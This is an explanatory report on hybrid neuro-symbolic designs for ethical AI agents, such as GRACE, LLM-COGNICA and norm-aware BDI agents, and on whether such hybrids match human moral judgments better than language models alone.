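| Task | In the therapy example | What the design specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn messages into facts | Infer that self-harm is foreseeable | Which facts the rules need | What makes the inference, and how certain it must be |
| Act within the permitted types | Call for help | The original agent does this, here a language model | How the model takes the permitted types into account |
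| Check that an action fits its type | Confirm that the number is an emergency number | A symbolic core, possibly with neural components to interpret observations | The method, and how strong a guarantee it gives |

In the example, the Moral Module must first recognize the morally relevant aspects of the message and add them to its internal state. GRACE requires the module to reason formally, but it can do so only once it has these facts. A simple pattern matcher could pick out a street address, but deciding whether "I won't be around much longer" makes self-harm foreseeable takes something closer to a language model. If that model misses the risk, the harm rule does not fire.

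"Harm is foreseeable" is also an evaluative label rather than a plain fact. The adviser's correction applies only if the harm is foreseeable enough, and the rules don't define that threshold.

The third task may need a language model too. Checking a phone number against a list is easy, but a therapy assistant mostly produces text, which is harder to check. If the permitted type is "don't intervene", for example, it can be unclear whether a reply that encourages the patient to ring a friend complies. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the Guard's check may be exact in some applications and at best probabilistic in others.

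GRACE grew out of work on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues restrict such an agent with a "shield", a filter that allows only actions in line with the reasons the system recognises. Case-by-case feedback then improves the shield.

In January 2026 Lisa Dargasz published code for two proofs of concept of GRACE, one for reinforcement learning and one, called Guardiance, for language models. According to Jahn and colleagues, these proofs of concept show that the approach is feasible and can guide behaviour in both settings. But their article gives no success rates and doesn't explain how Guardiance extracts facts from text. The team is now developing a full open-source version and plans to measure how much the moral guidance reduces the agent's performance and adds to its computing time, how reliably the agent follows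 the norms, and how well the system incorporates advice from real overseers.

### When the model also supplies the priority

In GRACE, people decide which reason takes priority, either in advance or through the adviser. In an example from the 2026 paper *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, a language model makes that decision. The paper pairs a language model with several deontic logics, which are formal systems for reasoning about obligation and permission. The model writes an explanation for a moral conclusion, and the logic is used to check whether the conclusion follows.

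In one case, there is a reason to give a medical treatment and a reason not to. The logic represents each reason as an obligation that holds under a condition, but these two obligations alone don't settle what to do. The language model therefore rephrases its explanation to say that the reason for treatment takes precedence if a certain fact holds. The logic represents this as another conditional obligation, to give the treatment if that fact holds. The fact does hold, so the obligation to treat follows.

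A program can verify that every inference in this argument is valid, but it can't check the premise that decides the case, which is that one reason takes precedence over the other. That premise came from the language model. A reader can at least find it written out as a separate sentence and reject it, which isn't possible when GRACE's neural module breaks a tie.

### Translating the policy instead of the situation

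A language model can also translate the rules themselves. In *LLM-COGNICA* (Koumi and Kakas, 2026), a developer writes a decision policy in ordinary English. A language model rewrites the policy in a controlled language, a restricted form of English with fixed patterns such as IF … THEN and ONLY IF. Another program turns these sentences into arguments, and a symbolic engine works out which arguments win. A language model then rewrites the engine's explanation in more natural prose.

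Their example is a policy for handling requests. Three of its rules come out as follows:

| Original policy | Controlled language |
|---|---|
| Requests should come through the helpdesk | IF the request is via the helpdesk THEN accept |
| Nobody but collaborating agents gets a request accepted | ONLY IF the agent is a collaborator THEN accept |
| Requests that lack the necessary approvals must go back | IF NOT necessary approvals THEN ALWAYS return |

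The engine accepts a conclusion if the arguments for it can be defended against every counterargument. An argument can defend only against counterarguments that are no stronger than it is, and its strength depends largely on the form of its sentences. A necessary condition (ONLY IF) is stronger than a sufficient one (IF), and a rule with ALWAYS is stronger than a plain rule, which is stronger than one with MAYBE.

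Suppose someone who isn't a collaborator sends a request through the helpdesk. The first rule supports accepting it, but the second is stronger, so the engine rejects the request. Its explanation includes both the deciding reason (the sender isn't a collaborator) and the weaker opposing reason (the request came through the helpdesk).

Now suppose a collaborator sends the request, but the engine has no information on whether the request has the necessary approvals. The engine can construct a counterargument by assuming they are missing, so it reports a dilemma between accepting and returning the request and identifies approval status as the fact that would settle it. The agent can then query another program that tracks approvals.

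GRACE doesn't apply a rule if the Moral Module can't infer one of its premises, just as if the premise were false. An engine like the one in LLM-COGNICA could instead report that the decision depends on whether harm is foreseeable, and the assistant could ask the patient a question before acting. The engine would also return an unresolved conflict as a result, along with the equally strong reasons for each side, rather than leave a neural module to pick a side.

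Translation can introduce errors, as it appears to in the helpdesk example. The policy states where people should send requests, but the translated rule states that requests sent there should be accepted. The wording also affects priorities. The policy states that "in general" managers' requests should "always" be accepted. The translation keeps the "always" but drops the "in general", so a phrase that the policy's writer may have used loosely becomes a stronger rule.

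Koumi and Kakas chose a controlled form of English so that developers could read the translated policy, compare it with the original and correct such errors before the agent makes any decisions. A policy has a limited number of sentences, whereas GRACE has to interpret each new message during the conversation, when there may be no time for anyone to check. But LLM-COGNICA still needs facts about each case. For a helpdesk, a form with a few fields could provide them. A therapy assistant would need a recognition step as well.

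### Leaving the normative reasoning to the model

*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposes giving the language model a much larger role. It argues that symbolic reasoning about norms is brittle and that agents usually need to know the norms in advance, which is unrealistic when a society's norms change. The model would find out which norms exist, identify which apply in a given situation, and help the agent choose an action that complies.

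In one example, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three. The child asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie has some general norms but not every way in which they might apply, so it queries a language model trained on childcare scenarios. The model identifies two norms that fetching the scissors would violate. Rosie then queries it for an alternative that would still let the child cut paper, and the model suggests asking the child's mother for permission to use safety scissors. Rosie tells the child this plan and carries it out. It also stores the specific norms it has learned so it can use them again.

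This design has a clear advantage over GRACE in unfamiliar situations. GRACE's assistant learned to report harm only after ignoring a patient in danger. A language model already has broad knowledge of what can hurt people, so Rosie can refuse the large scissors the first time a child asks for them. GRACE's developers could reduce but not remove this difference by starting with a fuller set of rules. Jahn and colleagues suggest taking some of these rules from professional codes of ethics.

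The drawback is that no explicit rule connects the facts to the verdict. The model determines that the scissors are dangerous, that this violates a norm and that the mother's permission would affect the verdict. It can generate an explanation, but no separate program derives the verdict from that explanation.

Rosie's memory restores some of this structure, since people can read and edit the stored norms. Like GRACE, Rosie collects new rules from individual cases, but it stores the language model's conclusions, whereas GRACE gets each new rule and a reason for it from an adviser. If the model is wrong about a case, the mistake becomes a rule, which Rosie may keep applying without consulting the model again. Savarimuthu and colleagues present their design as a vision for future research and have not tested it.

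They also want agents to learn norms from social reactions, such as being told off. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes prompts for a related task, in which a newcomer must work out a hidden norm of conversation. The language model writes down what each other agent seems to believe the norm is. It also grades how strongly that agent is teaching the norm and, separately, enforcing it, as "none", "weak" or "strong". A symbolic program could use these grades as labels, for example by adopting a norm only when several agents enforce it strongly.

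Discovering norms seems harder than following them. In *NormGym* (2026), the best language-model agent completed its task and followed the norms in just over half of cases. A language model that already knew the norms did both in about nine in ten.

### Norm-aware BDI agents

The first challenge Savarimuthu and colleagues list is fitting language models into existing designs such as the BDI agent. The agent's beliefs and perceptions would have to become prompts, and the model's replies would have to become actions the program can execute.

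The symbolic side of such an agent is already well developed. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several BDI agents that take norms into account, including one by Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck that changes its behaviour when it accepts a new norm. In that agent, an obligation adds a goal and a prohibition suppresses plans, but the agent can't choose to break a norm.

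Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, make this possible with ordinary BDI software. Their example is an agent that has to get to work and can walk, drive, use a ride-sharing service or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The developer turns this norm into a goal with three plans:

- buy a ticket, if the agent is a passenger
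- knowingly travel without one, if the agent is a passenger
- do nothing, if the norm doesn't apply

The developer links this goal to the public transport plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. Each option also gets a short description of what matters about it. Buying a ticket costs money but serves the public good, while travelling without one risks a fine and a loss of reputation. The agent compares these descriptions using explicit preferences and may decide to buy the ticket, break the norm or drive instead.

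Prohibitions on outcomes are harder to implement than prohibitions on actions. A BDI agent can easily follow "don't board without a ticket", because boarding is one of its actions. To follow "don't be on the train without a ticket", it would have to predict which courses of action lead to that situation, which standard BDI software doesn't do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the outcome instead, which often works. A therapy assistant would face the same difficulty with the norm "a patient's location must not become known". "Don't send the location" is easier to enforce, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning details that reveal the location.

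Winikoff and colleagues' design doesn't use a language model, and researchers do not yet seem to have built a norm-aware BDI agent that gets its facts from one. Connecting the two would be fairly simple, though. The language model could read a patient's message and add the belief that self-harm is foreseeable, which would activate the norm about reporting harm. The agent would then use explicit preferences to choose between complying with the norm and knowingly violating it, a choice that GRACE leaves to a neural module. A developer would first have to state whether preventing the harm matters more than the patient's refusal.

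## What changes when the language model proposes the options?

In most of the designs so far, a developer wrote the agent's plans and the language model helped to choose among them. Such an agent can only handle situations its developer foresaw, because it has no response when no plan in its library fits an event. In that case, a language model could write a new plan, which the symbolic program would then adopt or reject.

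Researchers have mostly tried this with plans rather than goals. Of the 98 works on machine learning in BDI agents that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 81 deal with representing beliefs or with planning. Few let a model generate the agent's goals, probably because a neural network's output is hard to verify at that stage.

### How a language model writes a plan

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, add plan generation to AgentSpeak(L), a widely used language for programming BDI agents. Their test agent stands on a grid and has the goal of reaching home. It perceives the adjacent squares and can move one square at a time, but it has no plans. When it finds nothing in its library for the goal, the program sends a language model a prompt containing

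- the goal and what it means
- the actions, beliefs and goals the agent can have, and those it has now
- the syntax and constraints for writing plans
- background on BDI agents, with advice such as breaking the task into smaller ones

The programmer has to explain the actions in ordinary language, because an AgentSpeak(L) action is just a name for a piece of code and doesn't describe its effects. The model may also take several seconds to answer, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend pausing only the goal that is waiting for the answer, while the agent keeps reacting to other events.

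The model's reply must follow a template with an event, conditions and operations. Each operation starts with a keyword, such as "execute" for an action or "achieve" for a subgoal. The model may invent new goals and beliefs but not new actions. An ordinary parser converts the reply into plans and adds them to the library, and the agent then uses them like its existing plans.

A good reply for the grid contains three plans:

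- if home is in this square, do nothing
- if home is in an adjacent square, move there
- if home is out of sight, pick a random free direction, move and try again

The agent has no plan yet for picking a random free direction, so when it reaches that step, it queries the model again and gets a fourth plan.

The parser can catch a reply in the wrong format, but it can't tell whether a well-formed plan is a good one. Ciatto and colleagues leave checks of that kind to future work. They ran the agent five times with each of four models:

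| Source of plans | Runs that reached home | Plans per run | General plans per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |

A general plan works for any object, not just for home. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of what plan generation can do now. It is more interesting that the plans that looked better worked less well. Gemini's plans were all general and misused nothing, yet the agent got home in only one of five runs. It got home in all five with GPT-4.1's plans, which misused a goal about once per run. Five runs per model is very few, but a person who approved plans by reading them could easily have picked the wrong set.

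### ChatBDI only translates

ChatBDI also connects a language model to AgentSpeak(L) agents, but in *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando use the model only to translate between ordinary language and KQML, the agents' message format. ChatBDI does add plans to the agents while they run, but these are fixed rather than generated by the model. They let an agent report its vocabulary and existing plans, and flag messages it can't process. Gatti and colleagues want users to be able to teach agents new plans in ordinary language, but leave this to future work.

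Suppose a user tells an agent about a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. ChatBDI first looks for the closest match in the agent's vocabulary, such as an earlier bid. The language model classifies the message as a statement rather than a question or a request, and fills in the new details:

bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)

The agent adds this to its beliefs, and its own plans determine what it does next. If nothing in the vocabulary is close enough, the user is told that the agent didn't understand.

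In tests with small models on a laptop, ChatBDI found the right vocabulary entry for 82.9% of sentences. The models classified the type of message correctly 63.6% of the time, and the best model did so over 90% of the time. They got the exact content right 25.2% of the time, and both type and content right only 17.5% of the time. Some of the errors were trivial, such as a wrong capital letter.

A mistranslation can still do damage. If the model translates "tell me whether the door is locked" as a statement that the door is locked, the agent may act on a false belief. But the agent can only choose among plans that a programmer wrote and could inspect in advance. When the model generates the plans, the programmer controls the list of actions but not how the model combines them into plans.

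### The option that nobody proposed

An agent can use explicit ethical rules to reject a bad plan, as the Guard in Jahn and colleagues' GRACE does, but not to choose a good plan that the language model never proposed.

Take a home-care robot whose patient mentions in confidence that they have fallen twice this week, and asks it not to tell the family. The robot has a rule to keep confidences and a higher-priority rule not to leave a patient in danger. The language model proposes two options and misses a third:

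| Option | Keeps the confidence | Addresses the danger | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the patient's daughter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Say nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tell the visiting nurse, who may already see the patient's health records | Yes | Yes | No |

Given the two options, the program correctly decides to phone the daughter. Its audit trail shows accurate labels for both options, the priority between the rules and a valid conclusion. An auditor could check every line without finding an error, and would discover the problem only by noticing that the language model never proposed an option involving the nurse.

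A mathematical proof that the agent follows its rules, like the one for the aircraft agent ETHAN, doesn't help with this. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe a scenario in which the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land. A planner returns three options, along with the principles each would violate. Higher numbers are more serious:

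| Landing site | Violations |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Damage to infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), flying too low (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Collision with people (5), flying too low (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to infrastructure (4), flying too low (2) |

ETHAN compares the most serious violations first, which rules out the field with people. The worst violation at each of the other two sites is a 4, but the field with power lines also has a 3, so ETHAN chooses the road. If the planner had left out the road, ETHAN would have flown towards the power lines. That choice would still have satisfied the property its developers proved, because the only other site, the field with people, was worse.

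*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar check that covered every combination of the available plans. It confirmed that an aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. This shows what the agent does when an option is missing, but not how often a planner will overlook a field that exists.

An agent given only two options will often miss one that people would prefer. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that preserved a core aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for instance by involving someone new, as telling the nurse does. People chose one of the added options about 61% of the time. These options were designed to be attractive, so the figure for real situations could be lower. People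 also rarely chose them in safety dilemmas where the model acts as an adviser.

### When should the agent look for more options?

Ciatto and colleagues' automatic version queries the model only when no plan fits. If the home-care robot already has a plan that fits, such as phoning the daughter, it never queries the model for a better one. ETHAN similarly calls its planner only when it has no plan left to try. A programmer can also build a request for new plans into an existing plan, but then has to foresee where the agent will need them.

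*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues) uses a trigger better suited to ethics. A robot shares a space with a second robot, which plays a human and may walk towards a dangerous object. A simulation predicts the outcome of each task that the first robot's ordinary control program suggests. If every task would leave the "human" too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the first robot could step into the "human's" path. The simulation tests these too, and a BDI program picks the best option.

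With this trigger, the home-care robot would have looked for other options, because both of the ones it had broke a rule. The robot would also need a more flexible planner. Bremner and colleagues wrote their planner for this one task and note that it doesn't generalise well. A language model could suggest options in many more situations, though it might still leave out the nurse.

### Who labels a new plan?

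Ciatto and colleagues' template has no place for values or norms, so a new plan enters the library without the annotations an ethical agent needs to compare it with other plans. A programmer supplied those annotations in Cranefield and colleagues' meal-ordering agent. ETHAN's planner labelled its own proposals, but the developers had hard-coded both the plans and the labels for each scenario.

An unlabelled plan is risky because the agent can mistake it for a plan with no violations. ETHAN ranks plans with the fewest and least serious violations highest, so a plan with no listed violations beats any plan that has one. An agent using this ordering needs a separate status for "not yet labelled", or it will favour plans that nobody has assessed.

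Plan generation creates two further problems for labelling:

- **Subgoals.** A plan can contain a subgoal for which no plan exists yet. "Get help for the patient" sounds harmless, but whether it breaches a confidence depends on a later plan.
- **Reuse.** Programmers like general plans because agents can use them again. "Tell X about the fall" is fine when X is the nurse. If the label stays with the plan, the agent may also treat telling the daughter as harmless.

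The language model could label each plan as it writes it, but it may then make the same mistake in both the plan and the label. Suppose the model overlooks confidentiality in 10% of the plans where confidentiality matters, and a labeller overlooks it in 10% of the plans it checks. If these errors are independent, both occur in 1% of the plans. If the same misreading of the situation causes both errors, the figure could be as high as 10%.

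Choi and colleagues' results suggest that a second language model could share the first one's preferences, so using one may not make the errors independent. Human participants wrote the added options for some of the study's dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote the rest. People chose the added options at nearly the same rate in both groups, 60.4% and 62.2%. The 15 language models chose them 41% of the time when a human had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The gap was about as large for the other models as for GPT-5. However, the two groups contained different dilemmas, so authorship may not fully explain the gap, and choosing an option isn't the same as labelling it.

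Dennis and Fisher proposed a stricter separation, in which a different program assesses each ethical feature and a symbolic arbiter compares the results. These programs can work differently from one another. Bremner and colleagues' simulation, for example, measures how close the human would come to danger, regardless of where a proposal came from. They tested the simulation successfully on real robots. But simulating a breach of confidence is much harder. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulations can capture how information flows within families or among health workers, which the home-care robot would need to know.

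### Other safeguards

Developers can also keep some hand-written plans on every list, so that the model can't leave out an option such as telling the nurse. These plans are reliable, but they cover only what the developer thought of. Dennis and colleagues tested a related arrangement in three aviation scenarios, where ETHAN tried its regular plans before calling the planner. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends a cautious default for when checks fail, such as only monitoring the situation or handing it to a person, but reports no test of this.

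A prompt could instead require particular kinds of options, such as one that compromises and one that involves somebody new. Choi and colleagues used separate prompts for compromises and reframings, and compared options from three language models with options written by people. Evaluators generally preferred the models' options, although these were somewhat weak on feasibility. A BDI agent could automatically filter out some impractical options by rejecting any plan that uses an action it doesn't have. However, Choi and colleagues didn't test the options as plans for such an agent.

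Human approval is the most obvious safeguard, and *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype that relies on it. The user describes a planning problem and names principles such as privacy. A language model drafts ethical rules for that problem and explains each one. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of the ethical features involved from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user also reviews. Finally, a conventional planner finds a plan, and the user sees this plan beside the one the planner would have produced without the ethical rules.

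Because the planner does its own search, a language model doesn't determine which plans the planner can consider. If the problem file includes the action of telling the nurse, the planner can find that option even if the model never mentions it. The model could still omit the rule about confidentiality, in which case the planner would have no ethical basis for ranking telling the nurse above telling the daughter.

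In an earlier evaluation, 82.2% of attempts to generate code succeeded, and the generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of textual similarity. Neither figure measures how often users catch a bad rule or notice a missing one. Users of the prototype also need to know some planning code, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that most of the intended users don't.

A person can't review a plan this carefully in the middle of a conversation with a patient. The robot could save the new plan as a draft and use a hand-written one until somebody approves the draft, but the first patient who needed the new plan would not get it.

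## Do hybrid systems match human moral judgments better than a language model alone?

Hybrid systems sometimes match human moral judgments better than a language model alone, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Hybrids built on GPT-4 sorted acts into acceptable and unacceptable about as well as GPT-4 did alone. They were much better at predicting how divided people would be, though partly because they had learned from people's answers. The other main comparisons used small or old models.

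The systems in these tests predict moral verdicts but don't act on them. They have no goals or plans, so the results apply to the recognition step and the formula behind it, not to a whole agent.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, combined GPT-4 with models from moral psychology. They used MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 scenarios in which someone may be breaking a rule, along with the share of people who found each act acceptable. The scenarios cover three rules:

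- **No queue-jumping.** Five people are waiting for a toilet at a concert, and someone at the back who is about to throw up goes straight to the front.
- **No damaging other people's property.** A stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house, and Hank does it.
- **No cannonballing.** A summer camp bans cannonballs because the splashes could ruin the art in a nearby tent. A bee attacks a child, who cannonballs into the pool to get away.

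Kwon and colleagues divided the work in three different ways. In all three, GPT-4 assigned a value to each morally relevant feature of a scenario.

| Hybrid | Who chose the features | What turned the values into a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's features | GPT-4 | A regression fitted to people's judgments |
| Psychologists' features | Earlier psychological studies | A regression fitted to people's judgments |
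| Psychologists' models | Earlier psychological studies | The studies' own models, or a regression for the pool, which had no model |

For the property cases, one feature GPT-4 chose was whether anyone had threatened Hank's son, and it marked this as 0 or 1 in each scenario. For the pool, one of the psychologists' questions was whether the children in the art tent would get distracted, and GPT-4 answered on a four-step scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The regression learned how much each answer raises or lowers people's acceptance.

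The psychologists' model for the property cases is a short formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (offer − β × cost)))

Here p is the predicted acceptability, "offer" is what the stranger pays, and "cost" is the price of undoing the damage. β sets the weight given to the damage, and γ sets how sharply the prediction changes with the difference. The queue model is a network of explicit preferences that can change with the context.

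| System | F1 | Accuracy (%) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4's features | 83.6 | 83.3 | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features | 84.3 | 84.1 | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' models | 84.3 | 84.1 | 0.11 |
| Psychologists' models, with feature values from people | 88.3 | 88.1 | 0.08 |

The hybrids and GPT-4 perform nearly the same on accuracy, the share of acts a system judges the same way as most people, and on F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases. The hybrids' F1 is at most 1.2 points higher, while rewording the prompt changed GPT-4's score by about four points. GPT-4's accuracy is slightly higher than the hybrids'. The hybrids' percentages fit 126 scored scenarios rather than 148. If 126 is correct, the hybrids got 105 or 106 right and GPT-4 averaged 106.

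Kwon and colleagues stress a much larger gain, of nearly 20 F1 points over the previous best system. That system used an older GPT model, so most of the gain came from switching to GPT-4. The earlier system also used MoralCoT, a prompt that leads a model through questions based on moral theory. MoralCoT raised the older model's F1 from 53.9 to 64.5 but cut GPT-4's from 83.2 to 67.0. Structure that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a stronger one, so a hybrid's advantage may not carry over to newer models.

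### Why the error fell so much

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted acceptability of an act and the share of people who accepted it. If 60% of people accept an act, a model that assigns a 95% probability to "acceptable" and one that assigns 55% both agree with the majority, but the first has an error of 0.35 and the second an error of 0.05.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models' preferences in moral dilemmas as almost deterministic, while people's are more graded. A regression fitted to people's judgments produces graded answers, and this alone could account for much of the drop from 0.29 to 0.10.

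Kwon and colleagues' main comparison lacks a simple baseline that replaces GPT-4's verdicts with average acceptance rates. If, on average, 70% of people accept the acts that GPT-4 calls acceptable, the baseline would replace each "acceptable" verdict with 0.7. This would probably reduce the error without any features or rules. In describing their regressions, Kwon and colleagues also don't mention holding back any scenarios for testing. A regression with many features and few scenarios can fit its own data well but predict new cases badly.

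The hybrid with the psychologists' models is somewhat reassuring, since it needed a new regression only for the pool and still had an error of 0.11. But those models come from the studies that supplied the scenarios, so they were also informed by people's answers to similar cases.

### When the model reads the facts too well

The same formulas correctly predicted about five more of the 126 scenarios when people, rather than GPT-4, supplied the feature values, so the difference comes from the recognition step. But in the property cases, GPT-4's estimates of the cost of undoing the damage were close to the real figures, while people often overestimated the cost, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-4 misread those scenarios.

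The property formula shows how a hybrid can estimate a cost correctly and still mispredict human judgment. With β = 1, γ = 0.001 and an offer of $1,000, suppose the repair costs $500 and GPT-4 estimates this correctly. The formula then predicts an acceptability of 0.62. But if people imagine that the repair costs $1,500, the formula gives 0.38, and most of them will condemn the act.

The same thing happened in a second experiment, on cases that no existing rule covers. Fishers on a lake can switch to a more powerful hook. One person switching makes little difference, but if too many do, the fish die out. People seem to judge such cases by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to switch did so, which psychologists call universalisation. The formula is

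P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where U(0) is how well things go if nobody switches and U(n) is how well they go if all *n* interested people do. The larger the loss, the less acceptable the switch. The constants τ and β set how strongly the loss counts and where the prediction starts.

| System | Mean absolute error | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
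| GPT-4 alone | 0.44 | 50 | 0.66 |
| Formula with GPT-4's estimates | 0.13 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Formula with people's estimates | 0.06 | 100 | 0.96 |

This is the best result for any hybrid in these comparisons. GPT-4 could work out what would happen to the fish but didn't use that prediction in its verdict, and the formula included it. People's estimates still predicted people's verdicts better than GPT-4's estimates did. GPT-4's estimates of the outcome, like the researchers' own calculation, stayed high until the number of users crossed the danger threshold, whereas people's estimates started to drop before that.

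However, the researchers already knew which formula suited the fishing cases. An agent would have to recognise that a case calls for universalisation rather than, say, comparing an offer with a repair bill. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to automate this choice, and that most moral situations have no such formula at all.

### Learning which circumstances matter

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, report a much bigger advantage for their system, COMETH, which predicts whether most people will blame an act, support it or stay neutral. COMETH matched the majority in roughly 60% of scenarios, compared with roughly 30% when they asked the same language models directly for a verdict.

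They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. The 101 participants were split into six groups that each judged 50 scenarios, so each scenario received about 17 judgments. COMETH then works as follows:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its core action, and a program groups the scenarios by action.
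2. Within each action, a second program clusters scenarios that people judged similarly.
3. The language model lists five descriptive features for each cluster and marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario.
4. A formula learns how much weight each feature should have in predicting a scenario's cluster.
5. For a new scenario, the formula picks a cluster from the marked features and predicts that cluster's most common judgment.

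In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The survey results are consistent with 10 people supporting the farmer, 4 staying neutral and 3 blaming him. The clustering program compares these shares with the average of each existing cluster, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. The nearest cluster is about 0.06 away, under the limit of 0.12, so the program adds the scenario to it.

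The formula is used to identify the same cluster from the text alone. It gives the five clusters scores of 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69, which convert to probabilities of 38%, 21%, 10%, 28% and 3%. The first cluster, which is the correct one, scores highest by a small margin.

The marked features include "late at night", "rural barn" and "armed attacker", but the description doesn't mention the stranger having a weapon or attacking anyone. In another example, a father steals food for his starving children, and the language model marks the theft as being from neighbours, warehouses, a fruit stall and a cafeteria all at once. Morlat and colleagues consider these markings consistent with what a person would choose, which is hard to accept.

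### Where the 30% comes from

The appendix gives higher scores for direct prompting than the headline 30%. The largest of the three models, Qwen 80B, scored between 0.44 and 0.46 depending on the prompt, and the average over all models and prompts is 0.44. The difference seems to come from how unusable replies, those without one of the three permitted verdicts, were scored. With one prompt, Llama 8B gave no usable reply to any euthanasia scenario, yet the table lists it as matching the majority every time.

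Subtracting the rate of unusable replies from each model's score gives an average of about 0.30, which fits the headline:

| Model | Direct prompting, appendix score | Unusable replies | Direct prompting, corrected | COMETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The 30% is probably a fair count of correct answers, but it reflects both poor moral prediction and failure to follow instructions. For Qwen, which always answered in the right format, the advantage is smaller, at 14 percentage points instead of a doubling. All three models are open, and two are very small. Random guessing among three verdicts would score 33%. The comparison provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026.

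COMETH also has an advantage unrelated to its symbolic structure, because it learns from people's judgments and the prompted models saw none. When Morlat and colleagues kept the features but skipped the step that learns their weights, the match fell to between 17% and 40%. They tested the learned weights on held-out scenarios, two at a time. But the clusters and features appear to come from all 50 scenarios for an action, including those later held out, which could inflate the result somewhat.

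In other tests in the appendix, COMETH is given each scenario's cluster, based on people's judgments. The cluster's most common verdict then matches the majority in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the action. Most of the errors therefore occur when COMETH has to find the cluster from features of the text.

Hand-made features don't seem to match human judgments better overall than model-made ones, though. Morlat and colleagues also tested the contextual features they had used to write the scenarios. These did better for euthanasia and protest but much worse for killing to protect, where the match fell from around 90% to 44%. Averaged over the six actions, both kinds of features give a match of about 59%. The program was also better at its first step, grouping scenarios by action, when it used the original text rather than any language model's summary. Morlat and colleagues caution that their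 scenarios have unusually uniform wording, so summaries may be more useful elsewhere.

### Adding rules to Delphi

Delphi, the model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, gives moral verdicts directly. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added a symbolic layer to it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* because it sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make. For example, its verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral.

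The hybrid first breaks the description into parts and has GPT-3 paraphrase it. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts separately. Another model infers the event's likely causes and effects, and a program searches these for terms connected with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Each rule produces a verdict. All the verdicts go into a constraint graph, which links those that contradict each other.

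A solver chooses which verdicts to keep. It gets 3 points for keeping each of Delphi's verdicts on the original description and its paraphrases, and 1 point for each verdict on the parts or from the rules. It also gets a point for each contradiction it removes. Dropping Delphi's original verdict loses 3 points, so it raises the total only if that verdict contradicts more than three of the remaining verdicts. The final answer is a majority vote among the verdicts kept. In the genocide example, Delphi's verdicts on the paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone and the verdict from the rule against killing are all negative, so the final verdict is too.

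The hybrid's accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged queries from Delphi's public website and fell by 2.0% on ordinary test cases. Jiang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because the graph also makes the verdict easier to trace. But they chose the website queries partly because Delphi did poorly on them, and almost any sensible change will look better on cases chosen that way.

The graph is also less transparent than the formulas in Kwon and colleagues' hybrids, because most of its inputs are already moral verdicts rather than facts or features, and the most heavily weighted ones come from Delphi. A reader can see that Delphi's verdict on a paraphrase outweighed a rule, but not why Delphi produced that verdict.

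### Newer models leave less room

Delphi's lead over general-purpose models has narrowed. In 2022, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Delphi got 92.8% of its test cases right, against 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-4 later reached 79.5% on the same kind of case without training on any of the data.

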